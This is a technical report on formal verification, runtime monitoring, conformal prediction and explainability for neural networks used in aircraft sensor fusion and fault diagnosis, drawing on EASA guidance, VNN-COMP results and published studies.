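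A verifier can also split the problem by which unit is zero. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. Otherwise, h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. The maximum is 2 in both cases, so these two cases give the same result as the four boxes.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then max(0, z) never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2,

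h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 2)/2

and when the two are added, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving y ≤ 2. Plain ranges lost the connection between the two units, and the lines keep it. In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack, so verifiers combine them with splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 work this way, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

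### Why exact checking can take so long

Each unit that can be either zero or positive within the region may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds rule out most cases early, but exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this difficulty on every network.

A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network once. But finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as a large family of well-known problems, including deciding whether a logical formula can be true. A benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe turns such formulas into networks. For example, the unit max(0, c − a − b) represents the condition "a or b or not c". If the inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true, the unit outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. With one unit per condition, and others to exclude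 inputs between 0 and 1, a verifier can determine whether all the conditions can hold together by checking what the network can output. If it could answer every such question in time proportional to some fixed power of the network's size, it could also solve the formulas in time proportional to a fixed power of their size, which nobody has found a way to do.

A verifier runs under a time limit and reports each property as proved, refuted or undecided. The worst-case running time is a poor guide to how long any particular network will take. One set of 45 collision-avoidance networks has 300 units and five inputs per network. Early checks of its 186 properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. On 60 questions about image classifiers, chosen to include many hard ones, the best tool left 22 undecided.

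A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winning tool settled all 18 questions about VGG16, the image network that the Fudan group reused, even though it has 138 million weights. In some of those questions only a single pixel could change, so most units could not switch between zero and positive. Another benchmark rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch while it still computes exactly the same function, and the rewritten network is harder to verify.

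### ForMuLA's bearing network

EASA and Collins Aerospace applied these methods to a diagnostic network in their ForMuLA project, which published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in ground maintenance. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along a window of recorded readings to detect patterns.

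Let x be such a window, with individual readings xᵢ, and let f(x) be the estimated life. The properties of interest have these forms:

| Property | If, for every i | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | x′ᵢ is within δᵢ of xᵢ | f(x′) is within ε of f(x) |
| Monotonicity | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ | f(x′) ≤ f(x) |
| If-then range | aᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ bᵢ | L ≤ f(x′) ≤ U |

Local robustness means that small errors in the readings change the estimate only slightly. If the allowed change, ε, is 5 flights, an estimate of 50 flights must stay between 45 and 55. Cofer calls this property stability and uses "robustness" for behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain. For readings that rise with wear, monotonicity means that a higher reading must never lengthen the estimated life. An if-then range limits the estimate in a given situation, such as to at most 20 flights when every vibration reading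 is high.

Ideally, robustness and monotonicity would hold around every window the network could receive. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced this global requirement with many local ones, each centred on a window from the test data. They left the question of how much this loses for later work.

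Their method has two steps. The first calculates bounds, much as in the vane example, to try to prove the property. The second runs simulations to look for a counterexample. If the method produces neither a proof nor a counterexample, the property stays undecided, because simulations can miss a counterexample.

EASA concluded that such methods can provide evidence for several of its objectives, including stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It also said that the tools did not yet handle large networks and many inputs well enough.

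### The bearing network in competition

In 2022, Collins also turned the use case into a benchmark for VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers. The benchmark has three convolutional networks with between 60,000 and 262,000 weights, each taking 400 to 800 readings. It covers the three kinds of property above. The robustness properties allow 2 to 16 readings to vary by 5% to 40% each, and the monotonicity properties allow shifts of 5% to 20%.

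The benchmark was still in use in 2025, when seven tools competed, including two that named it among their entries, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues record in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, thirteen tools took part in the competition, and these are some of their results on the 62 Collins questions:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
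|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v and nnenum (each) | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA | 45 | 0 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 | 44 |

None of the seven leading tools took more than 13 seconds on any of the last 23 questions, excluding start-up, and PyRAT never took more than 1.4 seconds. For networks and questions of this kind, computing time is no longer the obstacle it was for ForMuLA.

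Of the other two tools, CORA is suited to proving properties and SobolBox to refuting them. CORA calculates bounds, and it proved every property that could be proved but found no counterexamples. SobolBox samples inputs and searches near the highest and lowest outputs, so it found every counterexample. It also reported one property as proved, after 994 seconds, but this is not a proof because the true extremes may lie beyond the ones it found.

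The 17 refuted properties may not all indicate defects in the network. A script generated the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test windows, with limits that vary in severity. If 16 readings change by 40%, the bearing may well be in a different condition, in which case a good estimator's output should change. Engineers would have to examine each counterexample to decide whether the network or the requirement is at fault.

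Verifiers have bugs too. Over the whole regular track, the competition penalised NeuralSAT 94 times and nnenum 58 times for wrong results or missing counterexamples, though never on the Collins benchmark. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, had one penalty. A developer who wanted credit for a proof would need evidence that the verifier is correct. Agreement among seven tools is fairly good evidence, but it would be better if the tools wrote out each proof in a form that a small separate program could check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal. The need for such checks is growing. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties, but its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding tool, and aviation expects a very different development process for software it relies on.

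### Proving the wrong thing

A network that always output "50 flights" would pass every robustness test, even with ε = 0. It would also pass every monotonicity test, because its estimate never rises. Only an if-then property or an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that it is useless.

For fault diagnosis, robustness can be harmful. Suppose a verifier proves that a vane classifier keeps the label "healthy" for any error of up to 2° in each reading. Those errors include a steady offset of 1.9° and a slow drift from 0° to 2°, so the proof also shows that the classifier will miss those faults. Developers have to set the error bound δ above the noise they expect and below the smallest fault they need to catch. If the noise and the faults overlap in size, no value of δ will work, and the network needs another source of information or more time.

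The size of the proven region matters as much as the property. In the Collins robustness questions, at most 16 of the 400 readings vary and the rest stay fixed at their recorded values, whereas in service every reading has some noise. Even if all 400 could vary over a tenth of their range, the region would contain only 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of all combinations of readings. Far fewer combinations are physically possible, as with the synthetic sensor's inputs, but the competition does not measure how many of those the proofs cover.

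When a network has few inputs, a proof can cover every input in a bounded range. One set of 12 competition questions asks whether a safety property of a control system holds across its entire bounded range of states, which have two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12. This supports Cofer's view that simple networks could be the first to be justified for more critical uses. A synthetic sensor with 16 inputs falls between these control systems and the bearing network in difficulty. Diagnostic networks are usually hard to verify because a fault such as drift only shows over time, and each extra time step adds another input from every sensor.

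### Sensor noise over a window of time

Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) studied this problem on two networks in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*. One estimates a battery's charge from five signals, and the other estimates the remaining life of a simulated turbofan engine from 17 signals. Each input was a window of 30 time steps. They let the noise affect either one signal or all of them, at either the last step or every step.

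Their method describes the set of possible inputs as a centre plus adjustable amounts of certain directions, with limits on the amounts:

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where Cα ≤ d

Here c is the recorded window, each v is a direction in which noise can move it, and the inequality limits the amounts α. The verifier propagates this set through the network layer by layer. Because neighbouring values share the same α, the method tracks how they move together, which it couldn't do with a separate range for each value.

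For the battery, the requirement was an estimate within 5% of the true charge at each of 100 consecutive moments. The results were:

| Noise, relative to the mean | One signal, every step | All signals, every step | Average time for all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 of 100 proved | 100 of 100 proved | 36 s |
| 2.5% | 100 of 100 proved | None proved | 59 s |
| 5% | 100 of 100 proved | None proved | 92 s |

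Noise in a single signal did no harm even at 10%. Where the middle column drops suddenly from 100 to none proved, the network's robustness is undecided, because Pal and colleagues' method overestimates the range of outputs and does not look for counterexamples. They nevertheless describe the network as non-robust there. They also report that about 74% of the calculated range lay within the limits at 2.5% noise. This figure is not a probability, because the method does not show that outputs are spread evenly over the range.

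The engine results were much worse. The estimate had to stay within 10 flights of the true remaining life, but with noise in one signal at one step, it did so at only 13 of 100 moments. More noise of that kind did not change the figure. This suggests that noise was not the main problem, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network followed the true life poorly. They centred the limits on the true life, not on the network's noise-free estimate, so the test mixed accuracy with robustness, which a developer needs to check separately to know which one failed.

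Their check of monotonicity is also weaker than the definition. They fitted a straight line to the bounds on the estimated life over time and took its downward slope as a guarantee that the estimate keeps falling. But the line can slope down even if the bounds sometimes rise.

They left out the engine case with noise in all 17 signals at every step because the calculation was too slow, and they say such noise is unlikely in industry. It's easier to imagine on aircraft, where many sensors can share one data-processing unit. A faulty unit of this kind caused repeated alerts in the North Sea helicopter trial.

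### When only part of the system can be checked

Diagnostic systems seldom feed raw readings directly into a network. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a fault classifier for reaction wheels, the spinning discs that satellites use to turn. The classifier covers four types of anomaly, each with three levels of urgency.

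The classifier estimates friction in the wheel from its speed and torque, detects jumps in the friction, and counts them by size in two histograms. Simple thresholds identify two of the anomaly types. Small networks, each with ten hidden units, use the histograms to identify the other two, C and D.

Those networks are small enough for Marabou, a verifier that always reaches a definite answer on them. But the processing before them is a Python program with complicated calculations, which no available tool could analyse. Longuet and colleagues therefore worked round it:

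1. They took a recording that the system classified correctly and made ten altered copies, for example with added noise.
2. They ran the processing on each copy to get ten histograms.
3. For every bar, they noted the lowest and highest value among the ten.
4. They asked Marabou to prove that the network gives the original label to every histogram between those limits.

The proof in step 4 is exact, but the limits come from only ten samples. If a bar's height varies continuously, its height in an eleventh noisy copy has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten, and a histogram has many bars. Longuet and colleagues found that the limits changed little with more copies, and they consider the approximation good. They acknowledge that it may leave out histograms that noise could produce and include some that noise could not. The method therefore gives strong evidence about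 the network but only statistical evidence about the system.

The results are still useful to engineers because they show how large a calibration error the system can tolerate, which an ordinary test score would not. Rescaling the signal by more than 2% often changed the labels, but mostly from one urgency level to another. Losing up to half the data had little effect on the labels of most classes. The network did much better when the researchers checked only whether it still detected an anomaly, although the errors that remained under rescaling tended to be missed anomalies.

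Longuet and colleagues also looked for larger regions in which the label is certain. For anomaly C, they combined limits on each bar with limits on a weighted sum of the bars, and proved regions for the lowest urgency, the highest urgency and "no C". The region for the lowest urgency left out 11% of the correctly classified examples, while the one for the highest left out none. They found no such region for the middle urgency or for any level of anomaly D. These proofs establish the network's output inside each region, but data are needed to check whether every wheel that produces such a histogram has that anomaly.

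Most of the difficulty here came from the design, since nobody had built the processing with verification in mind. A developer who plans for a proof could keep the steps before the network simple enough for a verifier to include. Rule-based engine models like that of Henry and colleagues are another option.

### From the verified file to the aircraft

A verifier usually analyses a network stored in ONNX, a common exchange format, and treats its arithmetic as exact, but the aircraft runs compiled code that rounds every result. EASA asks developers, in its W-shaped process, to show that converting the network into this code has not degraded it. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do so in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*.

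One option would be to reproduce the trained network bit for bit. That is costly, because the result depends on the order of additions, the compiler and even whether the processor keeps an intermediate value in a register or in memory. Valot and colleagues instead ask how far the outputs may differ before the network breaks one of its requirements. For an average error, the rule is

error of the deployed network ≤ error of the trained network + d

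where d is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. They tested this on a network from Airbus Helicopters that estimates an aircraft's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit 0.07, which leaves room for d = 0.017. Other requirements left less room, and the strictest allowed only 0.008. These are the differences they measured:

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
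|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit version of a second network, which calculates loads on a helicopter, also passed on the embedded processor. For that network, the paper rejects two formats whose difference was 0.01, which is within the limit of 0.015, so either rounding hides the true figures or the table contains a mistake.

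The same reasoning can extend a proof to the network deployed on the aircraft. If a verifier has shown that the estimate changes by at most ε within a region, and the deployed network never differs from the verified one by more than d there, then the deployed estimate changes by at most ε + 2d, since each of the two outputs being compared can be off by d. With d = 0.0000007, the extra 2d hardly matters. Even so, rounding can violate a monotonicity requirement by making the estimate rise slightly where the exact one stays level, so the requirement should allow a rise of up to 2d.

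But Valot and colleagues measured d only on test data, with 4,288 samples for the weight estimator. If the samples are independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.07% on the share of similar inputs that exceed the tolerance. The tests could still miss a number that grows too large for its format, or a compiler error that affects rare inputs. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the limit to future research.

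Competitions have also had to deal with rounding. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if a fixed version of the reference software reproduces the violation exactly. This makes the scoring repeatable, but a different processor could still give a different answer in the closest cases. On an aircraft, a safety margin larger than the rounding error is a better solution.

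People can also introduce mistakes during the conversion. Valot and colleagues always had to modify the exported ONNX file before a code generator would accept it. None of the generators they considered supported the type of recurrent layer in the weight estimator, so they rebuilt the network by hand in a design tool for safety-critical software. ONNX also leaves some details of its operations undefined, including what happens when a number overflows. A working group is now writing a stricter version for safety-related use.

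## What protects the aircraft when a fault was never foreseen?

Tests and proofs cover conditions that developers described before the aircraft flew. If an undescribed fault occurs in flight, the network still produces an answer. A classifier can only output one of its known labels, and a fusion network turns even impossible readings into a number. In Lerro and Battipede's synthetic sensor, the 24 units' S-shaped curves flatten for extreme inputs, so an airspeed reading of 5,000 knots can only push the units' outputs to the ends of their range. The weighted sum of those outputs stays within fixed limits and may look like an ordinary correction to the angle of attack. Other checks that run during the flight therefore have to protect the aircraft.

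### Three ways a fault can be new

An unfamiliar input is unlike anything in the training data. For example, a bird strike leaves a vane reading 75° in level flight.

An unforeseen cause can produce inputs that look familiar. If both vanes freeze at 3° in cruise, every reading matches a normal flight until the aircraft slows down. Rising air had a similar effect on the synthetic sensor that Brandl and Battipede tested.

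Simultaneous faults combine failures that appear only one at a time in the network's training data. If each of 16 inputs can fail in five ways, there are 80 single faults, 3,000 pairs and 70,000 triples. Developers can train a network on all 80 single faults but hardly on every triple. An ordinary classifier also can't report two faults at once, because its scores add up to 1. Giving each fault its own yes-or-no output lets the network report several at once, but it doesn't add the missing combinations to the training data.

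Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three groups by what they look for. The first group checks for conditions outside the operational design domain. The second looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which lie inside that domain but differ from the training data. The third looks for signs that the network is wrong, even when the input is ordinary.

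### What each check can catch

| Check | Unfamiliar input | Familiar-looking input | Simultaneous faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits | If one value is extreme | No | If one value is extreme |
| Physical formula with separate sensors | Usually | Yes, unless the cause also affects those sensors | Unless the faults affect both sides |
| Distance from training data | If the difference shows in the inputs | No | Often, because the combination is rare |
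| Disagreement among networks | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Conformal interval | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |

Range limits would reject the 5,000-knot reading but would not catch the frozen angle-of-attack vanes. Comparing the vanes' reading with an estimate, pitch angle minus flight path angle, would reveal that fault once the aircraft slows. The estimate is wrong in rising air, but the lift equation still gives roughly the right angle of attack. A monitor using the lift equation could therefore catch the network's 1.9° error in rising air, provided the equation's error is smaller than that.

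Distance from the training data can reveal an odd combination of ordinary values. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance d, has the same form as the Kalman filter's residual test:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new input, μ is the average of the training data, and Σ describes how the inputs vary together. Suppose two vanes each average 4° with a standard deviation of 2°, and their correlation is 0.99. Readings of 7° and 7° give d = 1.5, which is unremarkable, but readings of 7° and 1° give d = 21, even though each is only 1.5 standard deviations from its own average.

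Two vanes frozen at 3° would look ordinary by this measure. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review such detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and identify inputs that closely resemble the training data as an open problem.

For the disagreement check, developers train several networks from different random starting weights. Where training data are plentiful, the networks learn to give similar answers. Elsewhere they can differ, so a wide spread of outputs is a warning. But networks that all receive the same frozen readings may well agree on the same wrong answer. Giving each network different sensors would make their agreement better evidence that the answer is right.

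### Prediction intervals and their assumption

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a network's output and guarantees how often the interval will contain the true value. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Keep N examples out of training and record the size of the network's error on each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number k, where k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and ε is the acceptable miss rate.
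3. In use, report the network's output f(x) plus or minus that error, s₍ₖ₎.

The guarantee for the true value y is then

P(|y − f(x)| ≤ s₍ₖ₎) ≥ 1 − ε

With 999 examples and a miss rate of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 1.2°, an interval of ±1.2° will contain the true angle at least 99% of the time. This works for any network and any pattern of errors. A miss rate of ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 examples, which is 99 for 1% and almost a billion for 10⁻⁹.

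*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to warn of danger in a flight test. It states that the new case and the calibration examples must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A fault that is absent from the calibration data breaks this assumption. The simple conformal interval also has the same width for every input, so it does not widen when the input is unusual.

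Even without a new fault, the guarantee covers only the average across all flights. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that it does not hold for individual classes, and that it fails when the proportions of the classes change. The interval could therefore be wrong on every flight with a rare fault and still meet its 99% target. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the miss rate also exceeds its limit when hard cases are more common in service than in the calibration data.

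*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of intervals or label sets containing the right answer fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight, but their results had almost no correlation with the size of the drop. Heavy reliance on a single input predicted the drop much better. The data did not come from aircraft, but developers could easily check how far a fusion network depends on one sensor.

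Conformal prediction is still a good way to set an alarm threshold for familiar conditions. If engineers calibrate it on healthy vane readings, they can limit false alarms to about 1% of such readings.

### A simple monitor with a fallback

The standard ASTM F3269 describes an arrangement for using a component that nobody can fully verify. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, explain its parts. For a network that estimates angle of attack, they would work like this:

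1. The network produces an estimate.
2. A monitor, written and certified as conventional software, checks the estimate's range, its rate of change and its agreement with the lift equation.
3. If the estimate passes, a switch sends it on to the flight computer.
4. If it fails, the switch selects a fallback, such as a simpler formula, a working vane or a message that the angle is unavailable.

The monitor checks whether the angle is physically plausible, so its designers don't have to foresee why it might be wrong. But a monitor that allows a 3° disagreement will let a 2.9° error through, and the rest of the aircraft has to tolerate that error.

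Switching to the fallback can itself be hazardous. Its output may differ from the network's last output, which could jolt the controls, and the system could flip back and forth between the two. To reduce these risks, He and Schumann allow for a gradual handover and limit how often the switch can operate. In the 2023 version of their paper, one rule switches to a second network only if the camera image has been poor for 10 seconds and that network has been inactive for 20 seconds. Such delays may suit an aircraft rolling slowly along a runway, but they could be too long in flight. On Qantas flight 72, the flight computers acted on a false angle-of-attack reading almost at once.

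### When the monitor shares the network's sensors

Suppose the network outputs a dangerously wrong angle once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses 1% of its errors. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with what caused the error, a wrong angle reaches the controls at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is the limit for a catastrophic failure on a light single-engine aircraft.

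Now suppose a tenth of the network's errors come from a bad airspeed reading that also misleads the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest. If c is the share of errors with a common cause and m is the miss rate for the others, the overall miss rate is

c + (1 − c)m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The rate of dangerous outputs is now 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 11 times the limit. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors would reduce this only to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, because the common cause accounts for nearly all of the dangerous outputs.

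Ordinary tests may not reveal a fault that affects both the network and its monitor. By the 3/n rule, a monitor that catches all 300 network errors in a test probably misses fewer than 1% of errors like those. But if the testers created the errors by adding noise only to the network's inputs, the result doesn't show whether the monitor would catch errors caused by a frozen probe that feeds both.

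The remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, power supply and data-processing unit. This is difficult for Lerro and Battipede's synthetic sensor because its 16 inputs already include most of the quantities that a monitor could use. A vane would provide an independent check, but the synthetic sensor is meant to make the vane unnecessary. An aircraft that keeps a vane and uses the network to cross-check it is easier to assure.

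### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested the three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They used 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended approach, the second checked four properties of the image, such as brightness, and the third checked for unusual values inside the network. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from the published results.

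| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors. But they also rejected so many correct outputs that the error rate among accepted outputs was only slightly below the 20.2% expected from rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and conclude that these monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

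They also tested the last two monitors on degraded images. With slight electronic noise, the image-properties monitor rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the network got right. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about a sixth of the errors, presumably because the blur left the four properties it checks within their usual ranges. The other monitor depends on the network's internal values, so it can fail for the same reason as the network. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and this monitor caught only 6% of those errors.

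Sensor fusion has an advantage over computer vision here. Dario and colleagues note that several formulas can check an angle of attack, whereas computer vision has no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

### NASA's search for failure conditions

He and Schumann used SYSAI, a NASA tool that searches for the boundary between success and failure, to analyse their system for steering an uncrewed aircraft along a runway using pictures from a camera on its wing. SYSAI runs a simulation, fits a statistical model to the results, and chooses the next test where the model's predictions are most uncertain or where the boundary seems to lie. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions was not feasible.

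The network was trained only on pictures taken at 9 a.m. In the simulations, its performance dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway, and by 3 p.m. the system had effectively stopped working. He and Schumann used this finding to write a monitor rule that allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The rule still allows operation for half an hour after performance starts to fall. It also uses clock time in place of the sun's position, so another season or runway direction would need different times.

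SYSAI also varied the position of dirt on the camera lens. One network worked better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the picture. Another was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor can switch between them.

At least one of the monitor's rules depends on the network's own output. The rule is meant to detect an aircraft that is near the right edge of the runway and has pointed further right for more than 10 seconds, but it takes both position and heading from the network. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the rule does not trigger. The monitor also receives satellite navigation data, but the published rules compare the satellite position with the network's only at the start of the run. He and Schumann do not report how many failures the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm.

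In a second paper, *SYSAI for System Health Management* (2024), He and Schumann applied the tool to a fault-diagnosis system for aircraft electrical power. This system uses conventional logic, but SYSAI treats it as a black box, so it could test a neural network in the same way. In one simulation, they disconnected one of two batteries and switched off some equipment 5 to 35 seconds later. SYSAI then mapped which starting voltages and delays would trigger a low-voltage alarm.

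The paper describes two problems that would also affect a network. Two faults can produce overlapping readings, and no diagnosis system can then tell the faults apart without another sensor or a better model of them. A rule that requires two low readings at once can miss a fault if one reading recovers before the other falls far enough. SYSAI can inject several faults together, so it is well suited to finding dangerous combinations. But it varies only the conditions its users choose, so it cannot find a failure that depends on something they left out.

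### Storing every known error

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built a safeguard that corrects every error a network makes on a fixed list of inputs. They used VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, and its counterpart for turns. Both already had tables of correct advice. The method has three steps:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
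2. Run them on every entry and store each input they get wrong, together with the right advice.
3. In flight, round the aircraft's situation to the nearest table entry. If that entry is among the stored errors, use the stored advice, and otherwise use the network's.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
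| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table on every entry, however poor the networks are. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's request for a limit on errors with new data, because every permitted input is in the table. The guarantee doesn't cover situations between entries, where rounding could make the advice wrong. An earlier safety net avoided this gap by proving the network's answers over small continuous regions, but only for a reduced set of conditions.

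The method saves less memory than the paper suggests. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a 4 GiB table for a much more detailed collision-avoidance system. Listing the right advice for their own tables, at one byte per entry, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets, and neither needs a neural network. A more compact format could reduce the larger safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, so the method might still save memory for larger tables.

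A safety net of stored corrections is poorly suited to sensor fusion. If each of 16 inputs were divided into ten bands, a network that was wrong on 1% of the combinations would need 10¹⁴ stored corrections. More fundamentally, a safety net requires the right answer for every input, and nobody can store the right diagnosis for a fault that nobody has foreseen. The method suits a network that replaces a known calculation, such as Collins Aerospace's function for suggesting cruising altitudes.

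### Checking one answer at a time

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that checks each answer as a classifier produces it. The tool makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of the input and counts how many receive the same label. It accepts the answer if the count is above a threshold and otherwise flags it for a person to examine. The threshold and the size of the alterations differ from label to label.

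They tested DEM on two image networks, including VGG16, which Zhao and colleagues reused for sensor faults. The test used small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The task was to accept genuine images and detect adversarial ones, which someone has deliberately altered very slightly to make the network mislabel them.

| | Adversarial images detected | Genuine images accepted |
|---|---|---|
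| DEM | 86–99% | 50–99% |
| An earlier method | 30–57% | 74–92% |

The ranges cover both networks and all ten labels. DEM did very well on frogs, but it rejected about half the genuine pictures of cats. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their results overall do not meet aerospace certification standards.

The test also gives little evidence about new faults. An adversarial image usually lies close to the boundary between two labels, so small random changes often move it back across. A new fault may lie far from any boundary, so a classifier that labels a frozen vane "healthy" may give the same label to all 1,000 copies, and DEM would accept the mistake. Katz and colleagues also removed every picture that the networks had originally misclassified, so the test left out the networks' ordinary errors.

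DEM can also sort answers into "genuine", "adversarial" and "unknown", and refer only the unknown ones to a person. A mechanic could examine those on the ground, but there may be no time for anyone to do so in flight.

### Does a learned monitor need its own monitor?

A learned anomaly detector can miss errors for the same reasons as the network it watches. It needs representative data, its behaviour is hard to trace to requirements, and an unforeseen fault may look normal to it. Dario and colleagues say that developers can verify and certify rule-based monitors, but most of their out-of-distribution detectors learn from data. A second learned detector watching the first would have the same weaknesses.

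A detector can be much simpler than the network. The Mahalanobis distance for 16 inputs needs 16 averages and 136 numbers that describe how the inputs vary together. Engineers can reproduce these from the data and prove which inputs the detector will accept. They still have to show that the data are suitable, but they no longer have to assure a large network. This doesn't apply to a detector that is itself a deep network.

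Another option is to let the learned detector reject outputs but never overrule a conventional monitor's rejection. The safety case can then rely on the conventional monitor alone, even though the detector may catch additional errors. This works well if rejection is safe. If the fallback is poor, an unnecessary rejection can be dangerous, so the detector also needs assurance against unnecessary rejections.

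Developers can also use learning to find a rule and then write it as ordinary code. He and Schumann did this with the time-of-day limit. A reviewer can read the rule, question the half hour after 2 p.m. and test a different limit. The objection therefore rules out using a complex learned detector as the only safeguard, but learning still has several useful roles.

### The cost of rejecting good outputs

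A monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of readings makes 900 false rejections an hour at 25 readings a second. Holding the last good value can cover an isolated rejection, and waiting for many rejections in a row before announcing a loss would filter out random ones.

But false rejections tend to occur in clusters. If the training data contain no flights in very cold air, a distance check may reject every reading on a cold day, even though the network is still accurate. Hodge and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. In their example, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should be able to work under black ones, although its network may become highly uncertain.

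For the small aircraft that Lerro and Battipede studied, the loss of angle-of-attack data must occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, even if the loss is announced. A monitor that shut the network down on one cold day a year would far exceed that limit unless another source could take over. Unnecessary rejections may be most common in unusual conditions, when the crew is already busy. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust the system.

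Unfamiliar readings may be the first sign of a new fault, so a fault classifier should not simply discard them. It can report "unknown fault" instead. On the ground, that report leads to an inspection. For use in flight, designers could set two thresholds. The system would record the reading for mechanics at the lower threshold and stop using the sensor at the higher one.

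## Does explaining a diagnosis make it safer to rely on?

A mechanic who receives an "unknown fault" report knows that something is unusual but not where to look. A named fault is more useful, but the mechanic still has to decide whether to believe it. Explainability is the ability to give a person a correct and usable account of why a system produced an output. If the account is usable but incorrect, it only makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

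### Who needs an explanation?

The 2024 concept paper from EASA has 19 objectives on explainability. The first nine concern people who build, approve or investigate a system, and the other ten concern people who use it. For a network that diagnoses faulty vanes, they amount to roughly this:

| Reader | What EASA expects | A question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and authorities | Methods that help link inputs to outputs, find remaining bias and rule out unintended behaviour | Which signals does the network use to recognise drift? |
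| Accident investigators | Inputs and outputs recorded in order, in memory that survives a crash | What did the vanes read before the nose dropped, and how did the network label them? |
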